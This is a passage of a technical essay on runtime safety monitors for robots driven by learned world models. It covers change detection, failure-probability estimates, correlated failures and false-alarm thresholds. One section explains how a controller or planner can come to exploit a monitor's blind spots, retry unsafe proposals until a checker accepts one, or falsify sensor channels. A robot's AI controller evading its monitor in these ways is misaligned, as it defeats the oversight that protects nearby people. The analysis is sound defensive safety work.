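If each step carries the same chance of harm h, and the mission lasts long enough, the probability of harm before an effective fallback is

1 − average of (1 − h)^(delay + d)

For a delay of exactly 26 steps, the probability of harm between model failure and a working fallback is 1 − 0.999^31, or about 3%. When the delay varies between missions, the probability is slightly lower than for a constant delay with the same average.

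At the other extreme, distance from a hazard can guarantee some time before any harm. A robot that travels 2 centimetres per step and meets oil one metre before a crossing takes 50 steps to reach it, as in the earlier example, so an alarm within 45 steps prevents every accident there. The relevant probability is then that of the alarm meeting this deadline.

The engineers can bound the probability of a late alarm for CUSUM, because its statistic is always at least as large as the logarithm of the evidence collected since the failure. With s = 1, that logarithm averages 22.5 after 45 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.7. It is below 13.1 with a probability of about 8%, so the alarm comes too late in at most about 8% of such failures. If the robot approaches the crossing at half the speed, the monitor has 95 steps to detect the failure, and the bound falls to about 0.02%. Slowing down near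 people therefore gives the monitor more measurements, and it also shortens the braking distance.

A monitor that checks a hard limit with accurate sensors doesn't need this calculation, because its deadline only has to allow for braking.

### Alarms within a fixed window

Most change detection theory minimises the average delay, but individual delays can still be arbitrarily long, as *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) points out. For the crossing, a more suitable aim is to maximise the probability of an alarm before the deadline. Tajer and Heydari (2026) study this problem in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*. They count an alarm as successful only if it comes within a fixed number of observations after the change, and they require a minimum mean time to a false alarm.

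If the window contains a single observation, the best rule is the Shewhart test, which raises an alarm whenever one likelihood ratio exceeds a constant. To keep the mean time to a false alarm at 500,000 steps, the robot's monitor would have to raise an alarm only for errors above about 4.6. It would immediately detect a shift of 6 in 92% of cases and a shift of 1 in about 0.015%.

For longer windows, Tajer and Heydari find the rule that maximises the average probability of success. It sums the evidence for every change that could have begun within the window and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold depends on the latest likelihood ratios, because promising recent evidence can make it worth waiting for another observation. When false alarms are rare, a constant threshold is nearly as good, provided the window is long compared with ln γ divided by the information rate.

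This is the same quantity as in Lorden's result. For the robot it is 26 steps when s = 1, which is less than the 45 steps available, but 2,620 steps when s = 0.1. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that when s = 0.1, no monitor with a mean time to a false alarm of 500,000 steps can guarantee an alarm within 45 steps in more than about one failure in a thousand.

Related work, including *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* by Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2012), studies changes that end after a while. An oily patch that the robot crosses in 45 steps is one example. An alarm raised after the robot has left the patch is too late to help with that crossing, even if it is correct.

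Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, instead fix the acceptable probability of a late alarm and look for the shortest deadline a monitor can meet, which they call the latency. They also limit the probability of a false alarm during the whole mission, as the robot's engineers do. If late alarms are acceptable in 5% of failures, the robot's CUSUM has a latency of at most about 50 steps for s = 1 and 4,930 for s = 0.1.

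Huang and Veeravalli prove that for long missions every monitor's latency must be at least roughly

(ln T + ln(1/α)) / K

where K is another measure of how different the two distributions are. For a shift in normal noise, K is s², twice the information rate. The formula gives 13 steps for s = 1, well below what CUSUM achieves, but it shows that the ln T in the robot's threshold is unavoidable. A longer mission offers more opportunities for a false alarm, so the monitor has to demand more evidence.

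A constant threshold also requires the engineers to know how long the mission will last, because CUSUM would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the robot drove indefinitely. Huang and Veeravalli therefore let the threshold grow with the logarithm of time. Later failures then typically take longer to detect. *E-detectors* (2022) explains that this is typical of any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

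### Lowering the threshold at the start

A monitor with a known horizon can instead demand less evidence at some times than at others. Cao and colleagues raise an alarm at step t when the evidence reaches

a^(K − t) / α

where K is the length of the run and *a* is a patience parameter. If *a* is 1, the threshold is 1/α throughout. If *a* is greater than 1, the threshold starts higher and falls to 1/α, so the monitor is less likely to respond to brief disturbances early on. If *a* is less than 1, it starts lower and rises to 1/α, so early alarms come sooner.

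The earlier alarms weaken the guarantee. The probability of a false alarm is still at most α when *a* is at least 1, but for smaller values the limit rises to α × a^(−(K − 1)). Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of tradeoff is unavoidable. If a threshold that depends only on time falls below 1/α at any step, the false alarm probability exceeds α for some e-process.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π₀.₅, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers introduced a fault in 180 runs, for instance by rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and α was 10%.

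| Threshold on the evidence | Limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs, given a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 46.1% |
| Starts at 546, falls to 10 | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 22.2% |
| Starts at about 3.7, rises to 10 | 27% | 10.6% |

All three monitors used the same evidence, so their results differ only because of when they raised the alarm. The patient monitor left far more runs unsafe than the constant-threshold monitor, even though both had the same overall limit α on false alarms, so α alone is not enough to choose between them.

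The low starting threshold raised no false alarms in 30 runs without a fault. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 10%. Some correct alarms were unnecessary for safety. In the 30 runs with the weaker of two pushing forces, the monitor stopped the arm 15 times, although the arm never left the box even without a monitor.

In many of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm moved too fast. In some runs with a strong push or a large rotation, it left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence. If a fault occurred in one run in a hundred, 10.6% would mean about one unsafe run in a thousand, still ten times the warehouse robot's proof error.

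## How likely the model is to fail, and why the terms are not independent

The miss and delay terms are both proportional to p, the probability that the model fails during a mission. The running example sets p at 0.01, but engineers would have to estimate it for a real system. Even with a good estimate, multiplying p by a monitor's average miss rate can give the wrong answer, because the conditions that make the model fail may also make the monitor worse.

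### Estimating p from operating records

The simplest way to estimate p is to count the missions in which the model failed. By the rule of three, 300 missions without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below 0.01, and 30,000 give the same confidence that it is below 0.0001. If the warehouse robot takes 50 steps a second, each mission lasts 200 seconds, and one robot could drive 30,000 of them in about ten weeks.

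Estimating p is hard mainly because failures can go unnoticed. When the robot slides on oil with nobody near and the monitor stays silent, the log looks like that of an ordinary mission. Suppose the model fails in 100 of 10,000 missions and the monitor detects 60 of these failures. An engineer who counts alarms will estimate p at 0.006 instead of 0.01 and see no sign of any misses. The miss term depends on the other 40 failures, and finding them takes a separate source of information, such as ceiling cameras or an inspection of the floor and tyres after a random sample of missions.

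The past missions must also resemble the future ones. Spills may become more common in winter, or when the warehouse buys older forklifts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that test results predict a program's reliability only if the test cases statistically represent its real use. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into one for another.

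### How far testing can go

Testing for very rare failures takes too long even when every failure is easy to notice. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure probability.

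Developers usually repair a program each time it fails. Butler and Finelli tried to predict eventual reliability from the rate of improvement, using data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

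Repairs have diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

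World models probably improve in the same way. Once the engineers have dealt with oil spills and worn tyres, p comes from many unusual events, each too rare to estimate separately. As in software, a fix can also introduce a new problem. If the warehouse washes its floors more often to remove oil, the robot may have to drive on wet floors instead.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses past observations to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose the engineers have sorted 200 recorded model failures by cause, and six causes appear only once. The estimated probability that the next failure has a new cause is 6/200, or 3%.

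If the engineers removed one of the 200 failures at random, there would be a 3% chance that its cause didn't appear among the other 199, because six of the 200 have causes that occurred only once. The next failure is in nearly the same position relative to the 200 already recorded, so the chance that its cause is new is also about 3%.

With p = 0.01, failures with new causes would happen in about 0.03% of missions. The monitor might miss all of them, which would add as much as 0.0003 to the miss term, three times the proof's error. The estimate is rough, since a count of six could easily have been three or twelve. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort the causes, because treating water, oil and detergent as separate causes produces more causes that appear only once. Finally, it assumes that future failures arise in the same way as past ones, so it doesn't account for changes in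 the warehouse.

### Expert judgement

When records are too short to estimate a probability, someone has to judge it. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, separate two kinds of uncertainty in that judgement. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as whether oil spills today. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world, such as not knowing how often oil spills. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

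For a single mission, the engineers can average over their epistemic uncertainty. If they are 90% confident that p is 0.001 and think it is otherwise 0.05, they should use 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. Most of this comes from the 10% chance that p is 0.05. British assessors allow for such doubts with a claim limit, a failure probability below which they accept no claim, however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby report that the limit is commonly around 0.0001 or 0.00001 for a whole system.

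### Setting p to 1

If the engineers can't agree on p, they can set it to 1, as Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone in effect did in their theorem about the taxiing aircraft. The bound then assumes that the model fails in every mission. Such a bound is always valid, because no probability is greater than 1, but it can be very pessimistic. The table gives the full bound for the warehouse robot, including proof harm and fallback harm.

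| Monitor | Bound with p = 0.01 | Bound with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0091 | 0.90 |
| CUSUM, for a shift of 1 | 0.0004 | 0.032 |
| Immediate alarm after every failure, with no false alarms | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

With p = 1, the bound is 0.006 even with the ideal monitor. This is 60 times the proof's error, because the robot can injure someone during the five braking steps or after it has stopped. It is still lower than the bound of 0.0091 for an unmonitored robot whose model fails in only one mission in a hundred.

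Even a crude limit on p helps the engineers a lot. About 30 missions without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below 0.1, which reduces the miss and delay terms tenfold. Rushby makes a similar argument about nuclear protection software in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*. The probability that the software fails on a demand is at most the probability that it contains a fault, multiplied by the probability that it fails on a demand if it contains one. Nuclear engineers have in effect set the first probability to 1 and tested until the second was below 0.0001, which Rushby regards as roughly the limit of feasible testing. If they could show that the first was below 0.1, they would only need to test until the second was below 0.001 to reach the same overall limit.

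Even with p set to 1, the miss rate still has to apply to the failures that actually happen.

### Easy failures hide hard ones

A monitor's average miss rate depends on how common each kind of failure is. Suppose the robot's model fails in three ways.

| Kind of failure | Probability per mission | Miss rate | Undetected failures per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spill | 0.0090 | 1% | 0.00009 |
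| Worn tyre | 0.0009 | 20% | 0.00018 |
| Unforeseen | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.00010 |
| All | 0.0100 | 3.7% | 0.00037 |

If the engineers test the monitor only on spills and worn tyres, in realistic proportions, they will measure a miss rate of 2.7% instead of the true 3.7%. The difference is only one percentage point, but the unforeseen failures that the test leaves out account for more than a quarter of all undetected failures.

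Suppose the warehouse fits drip trays to its forklifts and the spills stop. Model failures become ten times rarer, so p falls to 0.001. If the engineers keep using the old miss rate of 3.7%, they will conclude that undetected failures have also become ten times rarer, at 0.000037 per mission. The true figure is 0.00028, because the drip trays eliminated the failures that the monitor detected well, and it misses 28% of those that remain. Engineers tend to prevent the common, well-understood failures first, and those are often the easiest to detect, so the miss rate will often rise as p falls.

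The weather can also link the model's failure probability p to the monitor's miss rate. Suppose one mission in ten takes place on a cold morning. In 10% of those missions, condensation makes the floor slippery and the model fails. Condensation also fogs the monitor's camera on cold mornings, so the monitor would miss half of all failures. On other days the model never fails, and the monitor would miss nothing. Averaged over all missions, p is 0.01 and the miss rate is 5%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.0005 undetected failures per mission, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is ten times as high.

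### When multiplication is justified

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write two versions. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that makes one version fail is more likely to make the other fail too. If each version fails on one demand in a thousand, both are therefore likely to fail together more often than the one in a million that independence would imply. Experiments confirmed that separately written versions can't be assumed to fail independently. Butler and Finelli add that for extremely reliable systems no feasible experiment could establish independence.

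Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. They started with the Sizewell B power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. Channel A is a complex software system, and channel B is a much simpler backup. Everyone expects A to fail occasionally, but B may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Let a be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and b the probability that B is imperfect.

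The argument takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when it should. A dangerous failure therefore requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once a is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand.

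The probability of a dangerous failure is therefore at most a × b. Hard demands don't invalidate this bound, because step 2 already assumes that B, if imperfect, fails on every demand where A fails.

In practice nobody knows a or b exactly, and beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system was for, and then they should trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake makes both channels useless. The bound becomes

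C + (1 − C) × a × b

With their illustrative values of C = 0.00001, a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, this is about 0.00002. Half of it comes from C, so improving either channel could at most halve the total.

### Monitors that share causes with what they watch

For a monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby let A be the part that does the work and B the monitor. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + (failure rate of A) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect)

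where M₁ covers failures from mechanisms that A and the monitor share, such as a common sensor. If M₁ is small, a monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect makes undetected failures about a thousand times rarer than A's failures.

The monitor can also cause failures by raising false alarms. A second formula limits the rate of these failures to M₂, for shared mechanisms, plus the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms multiplied by the rate at which it raises them if it can. Littlewood and Rushby then weight both kinds of failure by how serious their consequences are. The monitor has to be far more trustworthy where a false alarm is as serious as the one that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 than where it only prompts the crew to run a checklist.

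The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel over Europe shows how a shared mechanism can defeat a monitor. The aircraft had two fuel computers and a separate unit that measured fuel levels and could warn the crew. But the warning system ignored this unit as long as either fuel computer seemed to be working, so the unit's warnings depended on the equipment it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

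### Does the argument apply to the warehouse robot?

Applying the argument to the robot means replacing "A fails" with "the world model fails" and multiplying p by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. This works for a monitor that compares accurate measurements with a hard limit, because such a monitor can be perfect. But a statistical monitor will miss some failures even if its program has no bugs, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1 and the product is just p.

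Littlewood and Rushby recognise this limit. The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified, but a roll rate above 40 degrees per second was a poor sign of faulty data. A sign like this matches the event it stands for better in some cases than in others, so they conclude that it has a reliability and can't be called perfect or imperfect.

The engineers can still use part of the argument by separating the monitor's program from the test it carries out. If b is the probability that the program has a bug, and m is the miss rate of a correct program on the failures that actually occur, then the probability of an undetected failure is at most p × (b + m). Whether the program has a bug is a fixed fact about it, so the engineers can multiply p by b. With b = 0.001 and m = 3.7%, bugs add 0.00001 per mission and the limits of the test add 0.00037. Formally verifying the monitor's code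 would therefore improve the bound very little.

The proof and the monitor also use the same world model. In a two-channel system, a misunderstanding that both channels share is the worst kind of error, because neither can catch it. The robot's monitor is better able to catch such an error because it compares the shared model with measurements. If the engineers have underestimated the noise, for example, the monitor can detect that the prediction errors are larger than expected.

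However, the monitor can't detect a mistake that leaves the prediction errors unchanged, just as it can't detect a missing specification. Suppose the painters put the robot's line 10 centimetres too close to a walkway, so people walk inside the lane the proof assumes is empty. If the engineers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mistake, they have to add up to 0.001 to the miss term, which is ten times the proof's error. Improving this monitor would not reduce the added amount.

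A second monitor that checks something different would help. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety argument for the whole system. For the A340, they suggest checking how fuel is distributed among the tanks. This check could have raised an alarm early in the flight. For the robot, a separate sensor could check that nobody is within braking distance, which would catch the misplaced line without using the floor plan.

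### Controllers that find the monitor's mistakes

Engineers usually measure a monitor's miss rate with one particular controller driving the robot. Suppose the monitor detects oil everywhere except in one dimly lit aisle, and 1% of the spills that affect the robot are in that aisle. Its average miss rate is then 1%. The engineers later install a route planner that learns to avoid places where the robot often has to stop. The planner may learn to route the robot through the dim aisle, because the monitor never raises an alarm there. The miss rate could then approach 100%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

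This can happen even if the controller learns nothing. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) studies controllers that propose actions to a checker, which either accepts them or hands control to a fallback. Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any given unsafe action, and its errors are independent. If the controller proposes ten unsafe actions in turn and carries out the first one accepted, the probability that it carries out an unsafe action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 proposals, it is 92%. Planners that generate many candidates or try again after a rejection do this routinely.

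Wan and colleagues therefore require the checker to be right about all the actions it would accept. An action is viable if it keeps the machine safe and leaves the fallback able to take over. Before each decision, the checker produces a set of acceptable actions. The checker is setwise sound at level α if the probability that this set contains any nonviable action is at most α.

The paper's main theorem covers every controller, including one that has access to the machine's true state and picks the worst acceptable action. The highest probability of a nonviable action under any controller equals the probability that the acceptable set contains one. Setwise soundness is therefore necessary and sufficient for a guarantee on accepted actions that holds for every controller. It isn't necessary for safety, because a nonviable action doesn't always lead to harm.

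Over a mission of T steps, the theorem gives

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where η is the probability that the safety argument for viable actions and the fallback turns out to be wrong. The controller must have no way of acting except through the checker. The engineers could then replace the controller at any time without repeating the safety argument.

For the robot, 10,000 steps would have to share a total of perhaps 0.0001, or 0.00000001 each. Wan and colleagues avoid this by calculating a range of possible states at each step so that the true state stays within the range throughout the mission with probability at least 1 − Γ. If the checker calculates viability exactly and accepts only actions that are viable from every state in the range, the bound becomes Γ + η. The range has to cover all the measured quantities together. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% range, the probability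 that all 13 are within their ranges is only 51%.

The paper is a draft and reports no experiments. It also assumes that the engineers can determine which actions are viable. They would use the world model for this, so the checker, like a Simplex switch, doesn't protect against oil on the floor. Under the theorem, the proof term still holds if the controller changes, but the engineers would also need a miss rate for model failures that holds in whatever states the controller reaches.

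### Errors that have no rate

A second theorem by Wan and colleagues shows what happens when a safe and an unsafe situation produce similar measurements. Suppose full speed is viable on a dry floor but not on oil. Let δ be the total variation between the measurements on the two floors. Then

P(accepting full speed on oil) + P(rejecting it on a dry floor) + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.1 and the robot must be allowed full speed in 95% of cases on a dry floor, any checker will also allow full speed in at least 85% of cases on oil. The engineers can avoid this by making the robot always drive slowly enough for oil, or by adding a sensor that distinguishes a dry floor from an oily one.

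Measured miss rates don't apply when an attacker causes such confusion on purpose. The engineers could conservatively count every attack as a miss, but the probability of an attack depends on the attacker's decisions and may change as soon as an attack becomes worthwhile.

Al-Eryani replaces the missing rate with a condition on the sensors. Suppose an attacker can falsify up to q measurement channels, and the monitor may intervene only when the machine has really left its normal operating region. Without measurement noise, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant quantities after any 2q channels are removed. The theorem assumes an immediate reaction and a controller that can reach the states the monitor can't observe. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety with certainty.

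The number is 2q because the monitor can't identify in advance which channels are false. If the warehouse robot has two position sensors and they disagree, the monitor can't determine which is wrong. With three sensors, each able to determine the position alone, it can reject a single false reading because the other two agree. Removing any two of the three still leaves one that determines the position, as the condition requires for q = 1.

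The monitor only needs the quantities that matter for safety. In Al-Eryani's simulated six-cell mobile network, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load. Channels that the attacker can't influence help even more. If these alone determine the safety-relevant quantities, the monitor can ignore all the others, however many are false.

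If the sensors don't meet the condition, the monitor can still protect the machine by intervening whenever any state consistent with the measurements is unsafe. Al-Eryani proves that without noise this monitor never misses a danger. But an attacker can then trigger the fallback at will by bringing the machine close enough to the edge of its normal region. For the robot, this would replace possible harm from missed dangers with repeated unnecessary stops, each with a 0.001 chance of injuring someone.

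## What false alarms cost and how they set the threshold

The warehouse robot's monitor raises an alarm when its evidence of model failure reaches a threshold b. Lowering b shortens the detection delay, but ordinary noise then stops the robot more often. The best threshold therefore depends on what a needless stop costs.

### What a needless stop costs

The most obvious effect of a false alarm is lost work. The robot stands still until someone has checked the floor and restarted it, and the goods arrive late. Lost work injures nobody, so the bound on harm doesn't include it, but engineers should still consider it when they set the threshold.

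The fallback can also injure people. Someone may trip over a robot that has halted in an aisle, or a forklift driver behind it may not brake in time. In the running example, this risk is r = 0.001 each time the fallback takes over.

Finally, people lose patience with false alarms, as the F-16 developers expected their pilots to. Suppose the warehouse staff switch the monitor off for one mission in twenty. The probability of harm in those missions is 0.0091, compared with about 0.00044 when the monitor is on with a well-chosen threshold, so the average over all missions rises to about 0.0009. The monitor's test results don't change, but its miss rate in use rises by about five percentage points.

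*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences for learned world models, recommends reporting false alarms, task success and recovery success together with latency. It adds that frequent unnecessary stops don't resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

### The threshold that does the least harm

With CUSUM, the probability of a false alarm during a mission is at most T × e^(−b), and the average delay is about b/I steps, where I is the information rate. The probability of harm is then at most about

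ε + p × h × (b/I + d) + r × T × e^(−b) + p × r

The second term is the harm that occurs between model failure and an effective fallback. It includes harm from the few failures that happen too late in the mission to trigger an alarm. The last two terms are fallback harm after false alarms and after true alarms, respectively.

Raising b by a small amount x adds phx/I to the delay term and removes about rTe^(−b)x from the false alarm term. At the best threshold these two changes cancel, so

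b = ln(rTI / (ph))

For a shift of s = 1, I is 0.5 and the fraction is 500,000, so b is 13.1. False alarms then happen in at most 2% of missions. The earlier delay calculations used this limit, which minimises harm in this example.

| Threshold b | False alarms per mission, at most | Delay harm | Fallback harm after false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 100% | 0.00023 | 0.00100 | 0.00134 |
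| 11 | 17% | 0.00027 | 0.00017 | 0.00055 |
| **13.1** | **2%** | **0.00031** | **0.00002** | **0.00044** |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.00035 | 0.000003 | 0.00046 |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.00045 | Negligible | 0.00056 |

Each total also includes 0.0001 for proof error and 0.00001 for fallback harm after true alarms. At the best threshold, the total is about a twentieth of the 0.0091 for a robot without a monitor, and detection delay accounts for 70% of that total.

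False alarms contribute little because, at the best threshold, the harm they cause always equals ph/I, the harm the robot does while the monitor collects one more unit of evidence. If the fallback were ten times as dangerous, b would rise by 2.3 and false alarms would become ten times rarer, so their total harm would stay at 0.00002. The delay term would rise to 0.00036.

Setting the threshold too high raises the total less than setting it too low. A b two units above the optimum adds about 0.00002, while one two units below adds about 0.00009. This matters because the formula requires p, which the engineers know only roughly. Suppose p is really 0.01. If they think p is 0.001, they choose b = 15.4, and the total rises only to 0.00047. If they think p is 0.1, they choose b = 10.8, and the total rises to 0.00058.

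The limit T × e^(−b) is also higher than the true false alarm rate. By the standard approximation for CUSUM, a threshold of 13.1 causes false alarms in only about 0.3% of missions when s = 1. Engineers who trust the approximation could lower b to 11.3, which would raise the false alarm rate to 2% and reduce the total to about 0.0004.

Most of the theory constrains the mean time to a false alarm instead of the probability of one during a mission. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Tze Leung Lai's work, explains that in 1998 he proposed limiting the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length. If the window is one mission long, this limits the probability of a false alarm during a mission, which the harm bound uses.

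### Adding the cost of lost work

If the only goal is to minimise harm, the best choice can be to halt every mission at the start, which limits the probability of harm to 0.001. For a fainter failure with s = 0.2, even the best threshold leaves a total of about 0.005.

To include lost work, the engineers have to express it in the same unit as harm. Let c be the cost of a needless stop, measured in injuries. If the warehouse would accept 100 needless stops to prevent one injury, c is 0.01. Each false alarm then costs r + c instead of r, and the best threshold becomes

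b = ln((r + c)TI / (ph))

| Needless stops accepted to prevent one injury | b | False alarms per mission, at most | Delay harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (c = 0) | 13.1 | 2% | 0.00031 | 0.00044 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1% | 0.00033 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 0.2% | 0.00036 | 0.00047 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 0.02% | 0.00040 | 0.00051 |

Needless stops are a hundred times rarer in the bottom row than in the top one, but harm per mission is about 0.00007 higher. People will disagree about the right value of c, but the choice hardly affects safety when a failure is as easy to detect as this one. When a failure is harder to detect, each unit of b takes longer to collect, so the choice of c affects safety more.

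Monitoring several assumptions also makes false alarms more frequent. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) studies a network with a separate CUSUM test for each link. With k independent tests, the mean time to the first false alarm is at least e^b/(k + 1). If the robot had ten such monitors instead of one, each would need a threshold about 2.3 higher to keep the overall false alarm rate roughly the same. The higher thresholds would add about 0.00005 to the delay term.

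The formula assumes that every step after model failure is equally dangerous. Sometimes the danger grows, for example if the robot's wheels spread the oil into other aisles. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes Vincent Poor's version of CUSUM, in which the penalty for delay grows by a factor β at each step. This version adds ln β to the evidence at every step, so it raises the alarm sooner than ordinary CUSUM with the same threshold. For a given mean time to a false alarm, it minimises the worst-case average penalty.

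### Shiryaev's version of the problem

Albert Shiryaev solved a closely related problem in the 1960s. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, present it as minimising

(average delay) + λ × (probability of a false alarm)

where λ is the number of steps of delay that are as bad as one false alarm. For the robot, λ is r/h = 1, because a needless stop and a step on oil both injure someone with probability 0.001. If a needless stop also costs c = 0.01 in lost work, λ is 11.

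Shiryaev's approach is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for each time the change could happen and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. After every step, the monitor calculates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability reaches a fixed level. If the change has the same chance ρ of happening at each step, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

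For the robot, ρ is about p/T, or one in a million. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the rule is equivalent to raising an alarm when a running sum of likelihood ratios reaches a/ρ, where a is the odds that the change has happened. The harm-minimising threshold of 500,000 is 0.5/ρ, so it corresponds roughly to odds of 0.5, or a one in three probability that the model has failed.

These odds follow from comparing the harm from delay with the loss from a false alarm. If the model has failed, waiting for one more unit of evidence takes 1/I steps and adds h/I = 0.002 in harm. If it hasn't, raising the threshold by a small amount avoids a matching fraction of the false alarms, each of which causes a loss of r = 0.001. The loss from a false alarm is half the harm from the delay, so stopping is better even when the model is twice as likely to be sound as to have failed.

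When a failure is conspicuous, a monitor can make false alarms much rarer with a comparatively small increase in detection delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a 1% chance of change at each step. Reducing the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.00056% only doubled the average delay, from 13.9 steps to 27.6.

The Bayesian version is most useful when the risk of failure varies. On the cold mornings of the earlier example, when the model fails in 10% of missions instead of 1% overall, the monitor needs only a tenth as much evidence, so b falls by 2.3. But the engineers have to supply ρ, which CUSUM doesn't use. Halme and Koivunen found only modest differences between several tests set to the same mean time to a false alarm. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, while Shiryaev's test was faster when the change came later.

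If the observations carry very little information, the best rule is to stop at a fixed time, making almost no use of them, which amounts to scheduled maintenance. Within a mission, this would apply to the robot only for shifts below about 0.001 standard deviations, but replacing tyres on a schedule may handle slow wear better than any monitor.

### How many alarms are real

In 10,000 missions, the robot's model fails about 100 times, and the monitor raises an alarm for nearly all of these failures. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of missions, that adds about 200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in three is real.

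If every alarm stops the robot automatically, harm is lowest when one alarm in three is real. That rate is more worrying if staff have to respond, because someone who finds a dry floor two times out of three may stop looking. Raising b from 13.1 to 15.5 reduces false alarms to about 18 in 10,000 missions, so at least 85% of alarms are real. This adds only about 0.00003 to the harm, whereas staff who switched the monitor off for one mission in twenty would add more than ten times as much. The risk of losing the staff's trust is therefore a good reason to set the threshold above the value that minimises harm.

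Test results can hide this problem, because test machines often fail more frequently than machines in service. One of the robot policies used to test failure detectors in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in only 51% of its runs. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 75% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. About 94% of its alarms would be real with that policy, but only about 13% would be real with a robot that fails in 1% of runs.

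### Robot monitors that cost more than they save

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether acting on alarms was worthwhile for two pre-trained robot policies, π₀.₅ and OpenVLA-OFT. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular checkpoints, then returned to each checkpoint and tried different responses. These included carrying on and a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, opened its gripper if necessary and pulled back. They ran 128,340 such continuations and used the logs to calculate the cost of stopping and starting again.

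For stopping and starting again, they derived the false alarm rate at which a monitor breaks even:

break-even rate = (odds that a run fails) × (average saving per failed run) / (cost of a false alarm)

The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs, and every failed run lasted until the time limit of 220 steps. A simple monitor that measured how long the robot's hand had barely moved detected 88% of failures, at step 133 on average, so each detection saved about 87 steps. The researchers counted a typical successful run of 97 steps as a tenth of a reset, which makes the average saving about 0.08 resets per failed run, including those the monitor missed. Each false alarm added the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to abandon a good run and begin another. The monitor would therefore break even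 at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its rate was 7.25%.

Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, false alarms were acceptable in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the policy and on which runs the detector interrupted. Keeping the rate that low was difficult with real monitors. The researchers set one learned monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks.

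Another monitor had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, but it missed some failures and detected others late, so using it led to an estimated 0.02 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

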